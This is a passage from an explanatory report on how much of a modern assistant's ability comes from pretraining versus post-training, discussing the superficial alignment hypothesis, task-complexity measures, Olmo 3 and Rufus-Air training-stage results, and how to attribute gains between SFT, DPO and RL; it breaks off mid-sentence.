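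Reasoning models may be a harder case for the hypothesis. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeated Lin and colleagues' token comparison with a 32-billion-parameter model that writes out long chains of reasoning. Its choices differed from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter base model at about 20% of positions early in a reply, rising to about 30% later. With ordinary tuned models, the difference shrinks as the reply goes on. Size alone doesn't explain this, because a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed with the large one throughout.

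Most of the words that differed were sentence openers such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". A model that writes "wait" may go on to find its own mistake, so these words may affect more than style. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the opposite view, that a thousand reasoning examples only teach a model to write out a skill it already has. Counting changed tokens can't settle the disagreement, because a change of style can also change the model's answers.

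### How much information does a model need?

Part of the disagreement comes from words such as "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format", which nobody had defined precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity that researchers can estimate. The complexity of a task T at performance δ is the length of the shortest computer program that scores at least δ on it:

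C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

They then let the program use a model with weights θ, without counting the weights towards its length. This gives a second quantity, C(T, δ | θ). The difference between the two quantities is the amount of information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

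No method can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers build programs and measure their lengths, each of which is an upper limit on the shortest length. A program might contain a prompt, a set of training examples or extra weights for the model. To save space, they compress text with the model itself, which takes about −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p. In the earlier example of instruction tuning, the base model gave the three tokens of the reply "Paris." and its end marker probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.4. Storing that reply would take 5.6 + 1 + 1.3 bits, or about one byte. Text to which the model already assigns high probability therefore adds little to the program's length.

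The programs were short. On school mathematics, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, just over half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%. On English-to-French translation, a half-kilobyte program raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU.

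This also explains why the rise in scores that Raghavendra and colleagues saw with more data doesn't refute the hypothesis. A small amount of information can produce most of a model's improvement, and the last few points may require far more. Programs much longer than 151 kilobytes hardly improved Olmo 3 32B further.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models before and after post-training. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach the best mathematics score they could get from it, and one of about 3 megabytes for IFEval, the test of stated constraints. The pretrained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, needed about 6.2 gigabytes for its best mathematics score. That is roughly the size of the model itself, so the program was in effect a new set of weights, though a shorter program may exist. After post-training, extending the program beyond about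 a kilobyte made almost no difference for either model.

On this account, post-training makes an ability easy to reach, so a user needs a short prompt at most. However, the post-training data for both models included the training sets for these two tests, so some of the sharp drop in program length may reflect training on the same kinds of problem.

Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best scores, from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. None of the programs the researchers tried, however long, brought the pretrained version to those levels. This is a reason to treat post-training as more than a convenient shortcut, although a program they didn't try might still reach those scores.

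The definition makes the two sides' results comparable, but it has no cut-off for how short a program must be for the change to count as superficial, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to choose one. A program's length also doesn't measure the work needed to find it, and a few hundred bytes can make the difference between a useless reply and a useful one.

### Which claims hold up

The best-supported part of the hypothesis is that strong base models already connect requests with suitable answers. Response tuning and the three rules are the best evidence, because neither gives the model information about which answer belongs to which request. A strong base model also needs very little information to start behaving like an assistant.

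A thousand examples can be enough to teach a model a good manner in short exchanges, but they don't bring it close to its best performance in mathematics, and light tuning or prompting is less reliable in longer conversations. Post-training can also add facts, and some changes of style affect whether the answer is right, so the claim that post-training changes only format is wrong if taken literally.

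The critics have shown that more post-training data improves measured performance and that judges can miss large differences in accuracy, but they haven't shown that the improvement comes from abilities the base model lacked. Scores could rise because post-training added abilities or because it drew out existing ones. Telling these apart requires testing how well the base model can do with the best available prompt.

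This also depends on how good the base model is. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025) repeated the URIAL test with two pairs of models, one with 8 and 9 billion parameters and the other with 1 and 1.7 billion, close to GPT-2's size. The table shows average scores out of 5 for reply quality, excluding safety.

| Models | Plain prompt | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
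| 8 and 9 billion parameters | 3.62 | 4.06 | 4.45 |
| 1 and 1.7 billion parameters | 1.83 | 2.83 | 3.74 |

With a plain prompt, 24% of one small model's replies and 37% of the other's were unusable because the model either wrote unrequested computer code or never stopped. URIAL reduced these failures, but they still occurred in 13% of one small model's replies. Ponce and Etchegoyhen found that the tuned versions were much less prone to them.

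These small models had far more pretraining than GPT-2, and prompting still left them far behind their tuned versions. GPT-2 probably has even less ability for a prompt to bring out. It does connect requests with answers to some extent, since adding "TL;DR:" improved its summaries. But the evidence for superficial alignment comes mostly from models that had learned a great deal before tuning, so we can't assume that GPT-2 already had the same abilities.

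## How much of the difference comes from better pretraining?

Pretraining has improved so much since 2019 that it probably explains most of what a current assistant knows that GPT-2 didn't. Post-training explains more of why the assistant answers a request at all. Their contributions are hard to separate more exactly because developers now include requests and good answers in pretraining data, so a 2026 base model has already had some of the same kind of training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

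### The growth of pretraining

Few developers publish enough about their pretraining for a detailed comparison with GPT-2. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a model family the institute released in late 2025.

| | GPT-2 | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
| Pretraining text | about 10 billion tokens | 5.9 trillion tokens | 5.5 trillion tokens |
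| Context length | 1,024 tokens | 65,536 tokens | 65,536 tokens |

The larger Olmo 3 model has about 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and was trained on about 550 times as much text, though GPT-2 was probably trained on its text more than once. At two dollars an hour per graphics processor, training the larger model and its reasoning version would cost about $2.75 million. Karpathy estimated $43,000 for GPT-2.

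The text is also better chosen. OpenAI used Reddit votes to pick pages for GPT-2. Ettinger and colleagues started from 252.6 billion web documents and removed spam, pages in other languages and other unsuitable text, which left 38.7 billion. Removing duplicates cut that to 9.7 billion. They then sorted the pages by topic, scored their quality, dropped the worst 40% in each topic and repeated the best up to seven times. To decide how much of each topic to include, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and checked how well each predicted the correct answers to test questions. Web pages make up 76% of the final mixture, academic documents 14% and computer code 7%.

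GPT-2 and the Olmo 3 base models have four tests in common. GPT-2's HellaSwag score comes from Wu, Waheed and colleagues, and its other three scores come from Radford and colleagues.

| Test | GPT-2 | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 52.7% | 68.9% | 75.7% |
| Most plausible ending (HellaSwag) | 50.9% | 77.7% | 84.8% |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 55 F1 | 72.8 F1 | 74.1 F1 |
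| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 4.1% correct | 32.6 F1 | 49.0 F1 |

The biggest gain by far is on factual questions, which the model has to answer from memory. The difference in scoring explains some of this, because GPT-2 had to match a reference answer exactly, while F1 gives credit for a partial match. But a rise from 4.1 to 49.0 is much too large to come from scoring alone. On LAMBADA, Radford and colleagues had already closed nearly half the gap between GPT-2 and Olmo 3 32B by adding a simple word filter to GPT-2.

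The CoQA scores need more care, because even in 2025 a base model's score can depend as much on the form of its answers as on what it knows. Gemma 3, a base model from Google with 27 billion parameters, scored only 12.4 on CoQA in the same tests, far below GPT-2. When Ettinger and colleagues turned CoQA's questions into multiple choice, Gemma 3 got 95.8% of them right. So it could find the answers in the passage but didn't write them in a form that the scoring program accepted. Olmo 3 had an advantage because its later training included billions of tokens of questions about Wikipedia passages, written to resemble tests of this kind.

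### The same model before and after post-training

If pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge, post-training should barely change its exam scores. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before RLHF and 74.0% after.

Post-training did make GPT-4's confidence less reliable. A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort N answers into groups by confidence and calculate

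expected calibration error = sum over groups of (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

where n is the number of answers in the group. On part of MMLU, the error rose from 0.007 to 0.074. GPT-4's confidence had been off by less than one percentage point on average, and after post-training it was off by more than seven. Next-token training favours accurate probabilities, because the expected loss is lowest when each probability matches how often that token really comes next. RLHF rewards the responses that people prefer, and nothing in the reward requires the probabilities to stay accurate.

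Multiple-choice exams also don't reveal a base model's main weakness, because they require only a single letter as an answer. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the base and released versions of GPT-4 on follow-up requests in conversation and found a large gap.

The table gives a newer comparison, between the base versions of Olmo 3 and the Instruct versions, which went through instruction tuning, preference training and RLVR. BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks, and MATH contains competition problems.

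| Test | 7B base | 7B Instruct | 32B base | 32B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.9 | 69.1 | 76.2 | 80.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 63.5 | 71.2 | 77.6 | 84.0 |
| MATH | 40.0 | 87.3 | 43.8 | 93.4 |

The exam scores rose by only 2 to 5 points, about what GPT-4's results would suggest, but the mathematics scores more than doubled. These numbers come from two different sets of tests, so small differences mean little. The base versions had worked examples in the prompt and at most 1,024 tokens for a mathematics solution, while the Instruct versions had been trained on solutions of up to 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. Some of the gain must come from having more space to work through the problem. Still, OpenAI's finding that post-training hardly affects test scores doesn't extend to mathematics in current models.

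### What "base model" means now

Olmo 3's pretraining data includes web pages from as late as the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out. By then, people had posted many conversations with ChatGPT online.

The quality filter also favours text that resembles an assistant's replies. Ettinger and colleagues trained it to recognise good pages using two collections of chatbot conversations, a set of instructions with responses, and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A page that reads like a clear answer to a question was therefore more likely to enter Olmo 3's training data, and to appear there several times.

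In mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, developers add requests and answers to the training data on purpose. They use the term "mid-training" loosely, and for Microsoft's phi-3.5 it meant adding more languages and longer documents. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that if instructions make up even 1% of the mid-training samples, the model needs far less instruction tuning later.

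Olmo 3's mid-training mixture has 100 billion tokens. About a third is web pages and academic documents, a fifth is mathematics and another fifth is code. Questions with answers make up 14%, worked reasoning 8%, and instructions with responses 6%. The instructions and responses total 6.1 billion tokens, more than half the size of GPT-2's whole training set and about 25 times what Wei and colleagues used to instruction-tune FLAN.

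Ettinger and colleagues left the chat template's special markers out of this data. In a trial that included them, the base model wrote the markers into its answers, which the scoring program then couldn't read, and the score on school mathematics fell from 49.4% to zero. With ordinary words in place of the markers, the model scored 46.0%. The finished base model was therefore trained on many exchanges with an assistant, but without the markers that usually separate the messages.

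The next table shows scores before and after mid-training.

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average) | 23.5 | 59.8 | 48.4 | 69.7 |
| Code (average) | 19.8 | 31.9 | 29.8 | 39.7 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 62.3 | 66.9 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
| Short answers and text completion (average) | 68.5 | 71.3 | 76.1 | 79.4 |

Mid-training more than doubled the smaller model's mathematics score with less than 2% of its training text. Some of the gain came from training on problems like those in the test. The mixture included about 100 new problems modelled on each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a benchmark that counts towards the average score. The learning rate also fell to zero during mid-training, which tends to raise scores regardless of the data.

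Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training on an earlier mixture with and without the instructions and worked reasoning, for the same number of tokens. The overall average was 50.7 with them and 48.8 without, and the largest difference was in mathematics. Because they removed both kinds of data together, the instructions may account for much or very little of the difference. None of these tests measures whether the model answers an ordinary request, which is where instructions should help most.

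Mid-training also weakens some of the evidence that abilities come from pretraining on ordinary text. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed very little added information to make Olmo 3 32B good at school mathematics, but the model had already read about 19 billion tokens of mathematics written or rewritten for training, plus worked reasoning and instructions. They reasonably counted all of this as pretraining, but in 2019 much of it would have counted as task-specific training.

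### Pretraining on nothing but requests and answers

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, went further and pretrained models entirely on instructions with answers. They made these pairs from ordinary pretraining documents:

1. They collected questions and requests that people had written to chatbots, search engines and forums, and turned them into about 18 million templates with blanks. One template asks what effects a certain medical condition has.
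2. A search model matched each document with templates that it could both fill in and answer.
3. Another model filled in the blanks and took the answer from the document, copying at least 80% of it word for word.
4. A judge model graded each pair from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept those with at least a 4.

For example, a rambling forum post about flossing became a question about the effects of diabetes, with an answer about gum disease and dry mouth.

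They then trained pairs of models from scratch. In each pair, one model learned from the original documents and the other from the same number of tokens of instructions made from them. The table gives the results for 300 billion tokens. MixEval draws its questions from many academic tests. In MT-Bench-101, an AI judge rates replies to realistic requests out of 10. The last column shows how often another AI judge preferred the replies of the model trained on instructions.

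| Parameters | MixEval: documents | MixEval: instructions | MT-Bench-101: documents | MT-Bench-101: instructions | Win rate of instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 18.5% | 31.9% | 2.8 | 3.2 | 65.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 24.0% | 33.0% | 3.5 | 3.9 | 63.6% |
| 7 billion | 33.0% | 42.6% | 4.4 | 4.3 | 59.0% |

On MixEval, the smallest model trained on instructions scored close to an ordinary model more than 20 times its size, but its replies were rated much lower (3.2 against 4.4). At 7 billion parameters, training on instructions no longer improved the ratings on MT-Bench-101.

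The individual tests suggest that, with this much text, training on instructions taught the model to use its prompt better more than it added knowledge. For the 1.8-billion-parameter pair, which is close to GPT-2's size, MMLU rose from 28.0% to 45.2% and DROP from 13.6% to 38.0%, while TriviaQA hardly moved, from 20.4% to 20.9%. MMLU lists the possible answers and DROP supplies a passage to work from, but in TriviaQA the model has to remember the fact. The ordinary model was barely above chance on MMLU, so it may not have treated the question as a choice between the options. Patel and colleagues argue that instructions also help a model absorb facts. Their smaller experiment, with 23 billion tokens repeated four times, gives this some support, as the TriviaQA score rose from 3.2% to 13.2%.

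Patel and colleagues didn't instruction-tune the ordinary models for comparison, though a developer would normally do that next, and a short round of tuning might have closed much of the gap. Their method also depends on post-training that Meta had already done. They used its tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct model to write examples that taught smaller models to make the templates and answers, so some of the Llama model's tendencies probably passed into the data.

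### A model trained on text from before 1931

Researchers can test whether a model needs modern data of this kind to become an assistant by pretraining one on text too old to contain any. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) did this in *Introducing talkie*, using English text from before 1931. They trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. Talkie is well above GPT-2 in scale, and the team planned to build a GPT-3-level model next.

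Levine and colleagues took requests and responses from old reference works with a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, dictionaries and encyclopedias, because ordinary instruction data would have given talkie modern knowledge and a modern assistant's manner. A cookbook, for example, pairs the name of a dish with instructions for making it. After instruction tuning on these pairs, they gave talkie new requests to summarise documents, supply information and carry on conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model from Anthropic, compared talkie's responses, and the researchers used its choices for online DPO, in which talkie keeps writing new responses as it trains. On a separate set of requests, Sonnet's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The researchers then did a last round of instruction tuning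 on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

This is the best available evidence that a base model can learn to converse without having read an assistant's replies during pretraining. It also suggests that instruction tuning on a narrow set of old books wasn't enough, since talkie's rating after that step was only 2.0. Levine and colleagues didn't publish a rating for the base model or the finished one, so we don't know how much each round of instruction tuning contributed. The rise to 3.4 may also overstate talkie's improvement, because the model that graded the responses had also supplied the preferences used in training.

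Some modern influence still reached talkie. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the larger one has learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Misdated documents and modern introductions to old books can slip through the date filter, but talkie is unlikely to have learned much about chatbots from them. The AI judge had a more visible effect, as the 7-billion-parameter version was "speaking in listicles" after reinforcement learning.

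Levine and colleagues also trained a model of the same design, with the same amount of computation, on modern web pages. This model did better on standard tests, but removing questions that made no sense from the viewpoint of 1930 roughly halved its lead. The two models were similar on core language understanding and arithmetic. The researchers attribute part of the remaining gap to errors in the scanned text. A separate experiment showed that clean text can matter a great deal even when the content is the same. Models trained on raw machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

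Giving talkie and the twin the same post-training would show how much an assistant gains from modern pretraining text alone. The project's Hugging Face page, talkie-lm, lists a tuned version of talkie but only a base version of the twin.

### Why the gap doesn't divide into shares

Attributing a fixed share of the difference between GPT-2 and a current assistant to pretraining, such as 70%, makes sense only if the effects of pretraining and post-training add together. Patel and colleagues' results include one case in which two improvements add together and one in which they don't. For example, the step from their ordinary 1.8-billion-parameter model to the 7-billion-parameter model trained on instructions changes both the size and the data.

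| Test | Total gain | Data changed first | Size changed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixEval | 18.6 | 9.0 from data, 9.6 from size | 9.0 from size, 9.6 from data |
| MT-Bench-101 | 0.8 | 0.4 from data, 0.4 from size | 0.9 from size, −0.1 from data |

On MixEval, each change accounts for about half the gain whichever is made first, but on MT-Bench-101 the instructions account for half the gain or none of it, depending on the order. GPT-2 and a current assistant differ in far more than two ways, and the effects of some of those changes surely depend on others. For example, RLVR works only if the model can already solve some of the problems.

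Comparing GPT-2 with a current assistant measures overall progress in building these systems, but it can't show that RLHF, or any other single step, made the difference. To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, researchers need to hold one of them fixed. Wu, Waheed and colleagues held post-training fixed by tuning GPT-2 and LLaMA on the same data, so LLaMA's greater size and better pretraining must explain why it made up far fewer answers.

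A modern model trained without instruction data is harder to find. The version of Olmo 3 from before mid-training comes closest, although the web pages it was trained on went through a filter that favours chat-like text. The Allen Institute has published that version, so anyone could give it and GPT-2 the same post-training and compare the results.

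## Which training step causes which gain?

Developers usually apply training steps in a fixed order and test the model after each one. How much the score rises after a step depends on that order, so the rise doesn't measure the step's contribution alone.

On a hypothetical test, a base model scores 10. It scores 50 after instruction tuning (SFT) alone, 30 after reinforcement learning (RL) alone, and 60 after both.

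| Order | Gain from the first step | Gain from the second step |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | 40 from SFT | 10 from RL |
| RL, then SFT | 20 from RL | 30 from SFT |

Either step can supply the same 10 points, so whichever comes first gets the credit for them. To find the overlap, take the score with both steps, subtract the score with each step alone, and add back the base score:

60 − 50 − 30 + 10 = −10

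A negative result means the steps partly duplicate each other, and a positive one means one step makes the other more useful. If RL alone had left the score at 10 because the model never produced a correct answer to reinforce, the result would be +10, since RL would add 10 points after SFT but none without it.

Averaging over the two orders in the table gives SFT 35 points and RL 15. That is a reasonable way to split the credit, but a developer can't use it to predict the effect of skipping a step. Leaving out RL would reduce the gain by 10 points, and leaving out SFT would reduce it by 30.

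OpenAI's 2019 experiment with GPT-2 is one of the few that compared training on demonstrations alone, RL from human feedback alone, both, and neither. On news summaries, human feedback raised the ROUGE score by 8.1 points when GPT-2 had no other fine-tuning, but by only 0.5 when it had already trained on demonstrations. Most published pipelines leave out the version with RL alone. The number of combinations to test also grows quickly, from 8 for three steps to 256 for eight, even if the order of the steps never changes.

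The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) found no comprehensive comparison of how SFT and RLHF models improve with scale. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues wrote that a systematic comparison of the two stages was still missing. The best evidence comes from a few open projects that publish scores after each training step, and from smaller experiments that change one step at a time.

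### Three steps in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 Instruct went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, the same order as Tülu 3, an earlier recipe from the Allen Institute. Ettinger and colleagues report its scores after each step, including on AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from a US school mathematics competition.

| Test | 7B: SFT | DPO | RL | 32B: SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
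| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 51.0 | 69.3 | 71.2 | 69.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| IFBench | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

DPO brought the largest gains on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares replies to ordinary requests. RL then lowered those scores. Tülu 3's AlpacaEval score had also jumped after DPO. RL helped the larger model most on AIME, raising its score from 23.3 to 57.9. IFEval scores were already high after SFT and changed little afterwards.

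The gain on BIG-Bench Hard is harder to interpret. With worked examples in the prompt, the two base models had scored 63.5 and 77.6, higher than either model scored after SFT. The large rise after DPO may therefore come partly from restoring an ability the base models already had.

The names of the steps also hide a good deal:

- SFT came in two rounds. Olmo 3 Instruct started from a version that had already learned from long worked reasoning for a different model, Olmo 3 Think. In a trial, this head start raised the MATH score from 60.3 to 65.9 but left AlpacaEval unchanged.
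- DPO used no new human choices. In many pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the chosen response and a tiny one wrote the rejected response. In others, GPT-4.1 acted as the judge.
- The RL step mixed mathematics and code with general chat, so not all of its rewards came from automatic checks of a right answer.

The rise in AlpacaEval scores is therefore good evidence that training on pairs of better and worse responses helps, but it is little evidence about the effect of human feedback in particular.

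Ettinger and colleagues also tested RLVR without DPO on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. GPQA contains difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

| Test | SFT | SFT and DPO | SFT and RLVR | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tests | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
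| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |

On average, RLVR added 1.8 points without DPO and 1.4 points after it, so their gains hardly overlapped. But the effect varied widely between benchmarks. On AIME, RLVR added 4.8 points without DPO and only 1.5 after it, much as in the invented example. On GPQA, it lowered the score by 3.1 points without DPO and raised it by 1.6 after DPO.

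These scores come from a single run, and some of the differences are small enough to be noise. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated tests of one model on AIME 2025 differed by 4.6 points. The most convincing result is on IFEval, where RLVR raised the score by about five or six points with or without DPO.

In another experiment, Ettinger and colleagues kept the good responses the same and changed how the model learned from them. They started with an SFT version of the 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 70.3. When they trained it to imitate the large Qwen model's responses, its average fell to 64.5. When they instead trained the same SFT version with DPO, using those responses as the chosen ones and the tiny model's as the rejected ones, its average rose to 72.9.

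This is strong evidence that DPO can improve a model when further imitation of the same responses can't. The difference must come from the rejected responses and the way DPO uses them. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that imitation failed because the Qwen responses were weaker than the demonstrations the model had already seen. A model with less SFT might well have gained from imitating them.

DPO's benefit also depended on the preference pairs. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the researchers first tried to improve on an older preference data set by using stronger models to write the responses and a stronger judge to compare them. This didn't help and sometimes made results worse, probably because both responses in a pair were now good. DPO worked much better once they included a weak model's response in every set and used the worst response in the set as the rejected one. Since DPO itself hadn't changed,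 its effect can't be separated from the effect of its data.

### A difference that may come from SFT

Olmo 3's intermediate versions are public, so other researchers can look for the step at which a behaviour appears. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) did this in a study of how 20 models choose between gambles, such as a 70% chance of $100. The researchers varied the order of the options, whether the model faced gains or losses, and whether it had to explain its choice.

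The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models mostly picked the option with the higher expected payoff, no matter how the researchers presented it. Conversational models were much more sensitive to order and wording. Olmo 3 Think was in the first group and Olmo 3 Instruct in the second, although both have the same base model.

Ge and colleagues then tested the versions from each post-training step and found no systematic effect of DPO or RLVR. They hypothesize that the two models diverged during SFT, but they infer this by ruling out the later steps, and their tests used variations on only three pairs of gambles.

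Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT started from the SFT version of the Think model, so the two models share a first round of SFT as well as a base model. If the hypothesis is right, the second round of SFT must have undone some of the effect of the first. That is plausible, since the second round taught the model to answer without writing out its reasoning. The Think model may choose more consistently simply because it works through the calculation before it answers.

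### Eight steps in Rufus-Air

Rufus-Air, which Chang and colleagues at Amazon described in September 2026, has a much longer pipeline. They started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and trained it in eight stages. They ordered the stages so that those with hard-to-exploit rewards came first and RLHF came last. The table shows the main gains in the seven stages after SFT.

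| Stage | What earned a reward | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning RL | A correct final answer | GPQA | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding RL | Code that passes every test | LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction-following RL | Meeting every requirement on a list | IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| | | MultiChallenge | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| General agent | Completing a task with software tools | Tau2-Retail (customer service) | 74.0 | 83.8 |
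| Coding agent | A repair or terminal task that passes its tests | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Search agent | An answer that an AI judge accepts | BrowseComp (web research) | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RLHF | A high score from a reward model | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| | | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

The 24.7-point gain on MultiChallenge is the most relevant to understanding users, because the test checks whether a model remembers and applies what a user said earlier. The instruction-following stage used about 14,000 single requests, each with several constraints, and 13,000 conversations averaging six turns. In the conversations, an AI model played a user who added instructions, revised old ones and tried to make the assistant fail.

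The model earned a reward only if its last reply met every requirement. One requirement was to avoid shellfish dishes because the user had mentioned an allergy in the first message, which closely resembles MultiChallenge's example of a girlfriend with a nut allergy. Chang and colleagues screened their training data for overlap with the tests, so the model probably didn't memorise the answers, but it did practise the same kind of task. The result is good evidence that a model can learn to use earlier messages when the reward depends on it.

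Chang and colleagues found that instruction-following RL brought larger gains after Reasoning RL than directly after SFT, especially for complex instructions, though they give no figures for this comparison. They attribute the difference to a model's need to reason about several constraints before it can satisfy them all. Some of the 24.7 points therefore depend on the combination of stages.

For most stages, Chang and colleagues report scores on a few tests outside the stage's own targets, but they didn't run the same tests after every stage, so it is hard to tell where some gains arose. IFBench scores had already risen from 57.8 after SFT to 63.8 by the end of Coding RL, although neither stage in between rewarded following constraints. MultiChallenge scores rose by another ten points after instruction-following RL, to 65.8 in the finished model, and nobody tested which later stage was responsible.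 Gains can also disappear. The finished model scored 65.6 on SWE-bench Verified, the same as before the coding-agent stage.

The effect of SFT is even less clear, because Chang and colleagues compared their SFT version with the GLM-4.5-Air assistant released by the base model's developer, not with the base model itself. Their version scored 24.2 points higher on IFBench and 5.7 points lower on GPQA. SFT alone can therefore beat another developer's complete pipeline at following constraints, but this comparison doesn't measure how much SFT improved the base model.

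Comparing finished assistants built from the same base model shows the effect of post-training as a whole more clearly. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 also started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base.

| Test | Rufus-Air | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 76.9 | 33.6 | 29.3 |
| MultiChallenge | 65.8 | 36.0 | 36.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| GPQA | 75.6 | 73.9 | 72.4 |

The three assistants differ by only a few points in mathematics and science, but by more than 40 points on IFBench. Pretraining can't explain that gap, because all three had the same base model.

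### What RLHF did in Rufus-Air

In the last stage, Rufus-Air generated replies to 75,815 prompts from a public preference data set, and an existing open reward model scored them. Chang and colleagues collected no new human judgements and did not use the data set's preference labels. They also subtracted points for excessive length, because replies had grown longer during the earlier stages without becoming more useful.

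During RLHF, win rates on Arena-Hard rose by 6.0 points on hard prompts and 14.4 points on creative writing. The other tests tracked during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points. RLHF therefore seems to have improved open-ended replies with little effect on mathematics or on following constraints.

Part of the creative-writing gain may come from RLHF restoring a skill that the model lost while it trained on code and tools. Rufus-Air scored 38.6 before RLHF, and its final score of 53.0 is still below the 60.3 of the released GLM-4.5-Air. Chang and colleagues report no creative-writing score from before the search-agent stage, so their results can't confirm or rule out an earlier loss.

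The choice of prompts also changed the outcome. When the researchers tried a more varied set, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They think the reward model couldn't score replies to those prompts reliably. DPO in Olmo 3 also helped or harmed depending on the data.

### Reinforcement learning without SFT

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with one billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then trained these copies with SFT, with SFT followed by RLVR, or with RLVR alone, which most pipelines leave out. All the later training was in mathematics, and the reward depended on reaching the right answer in the required format.

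After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the share of GSM8K school mathematics problems that the model solved on its first attempt from about 2% to about 18%. With 10 billion tokens or more, RL alone did better than SFT alone and about as well as SFT followed by RL. Researchers who trained in the standard order, SFT and then RL, would have credited SFT with much of a gain that RL could have produced alone.

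That result depends on how good the demonstrations are. The researchers normally used one worked solution per problem for SFT. When they used all the solutions they had, about 23 per problem, SFT followed by RL gave the best first-attempt accuracy. RL alone was also less effective than SFT on harder competition problems, but it caught up when the researchers added 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to pretraining. Making the model four times larger raised its scores but didn't increase the gain from RL.

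SFT on mathematics lowered scores on six general tests by an average of 4 to 8 points, while RL left them almost unchanged. This fits InstructGPT's results, where some of the losses on standard tests were already present after SFT.

The experiment shows that SFT isn't always necessary before RL, but only for problems whose answers a program can check. The pretraining text included some of the FLAN instruction data, so the model had already seen requests with answers. Some of the earliest copies didn't improve at all in some runs. The results above leave those runs out, so they overstate how reliably RL works that early in pretraining.

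### Does reinforcement learning add ability or reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it solve familiar ones more often. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

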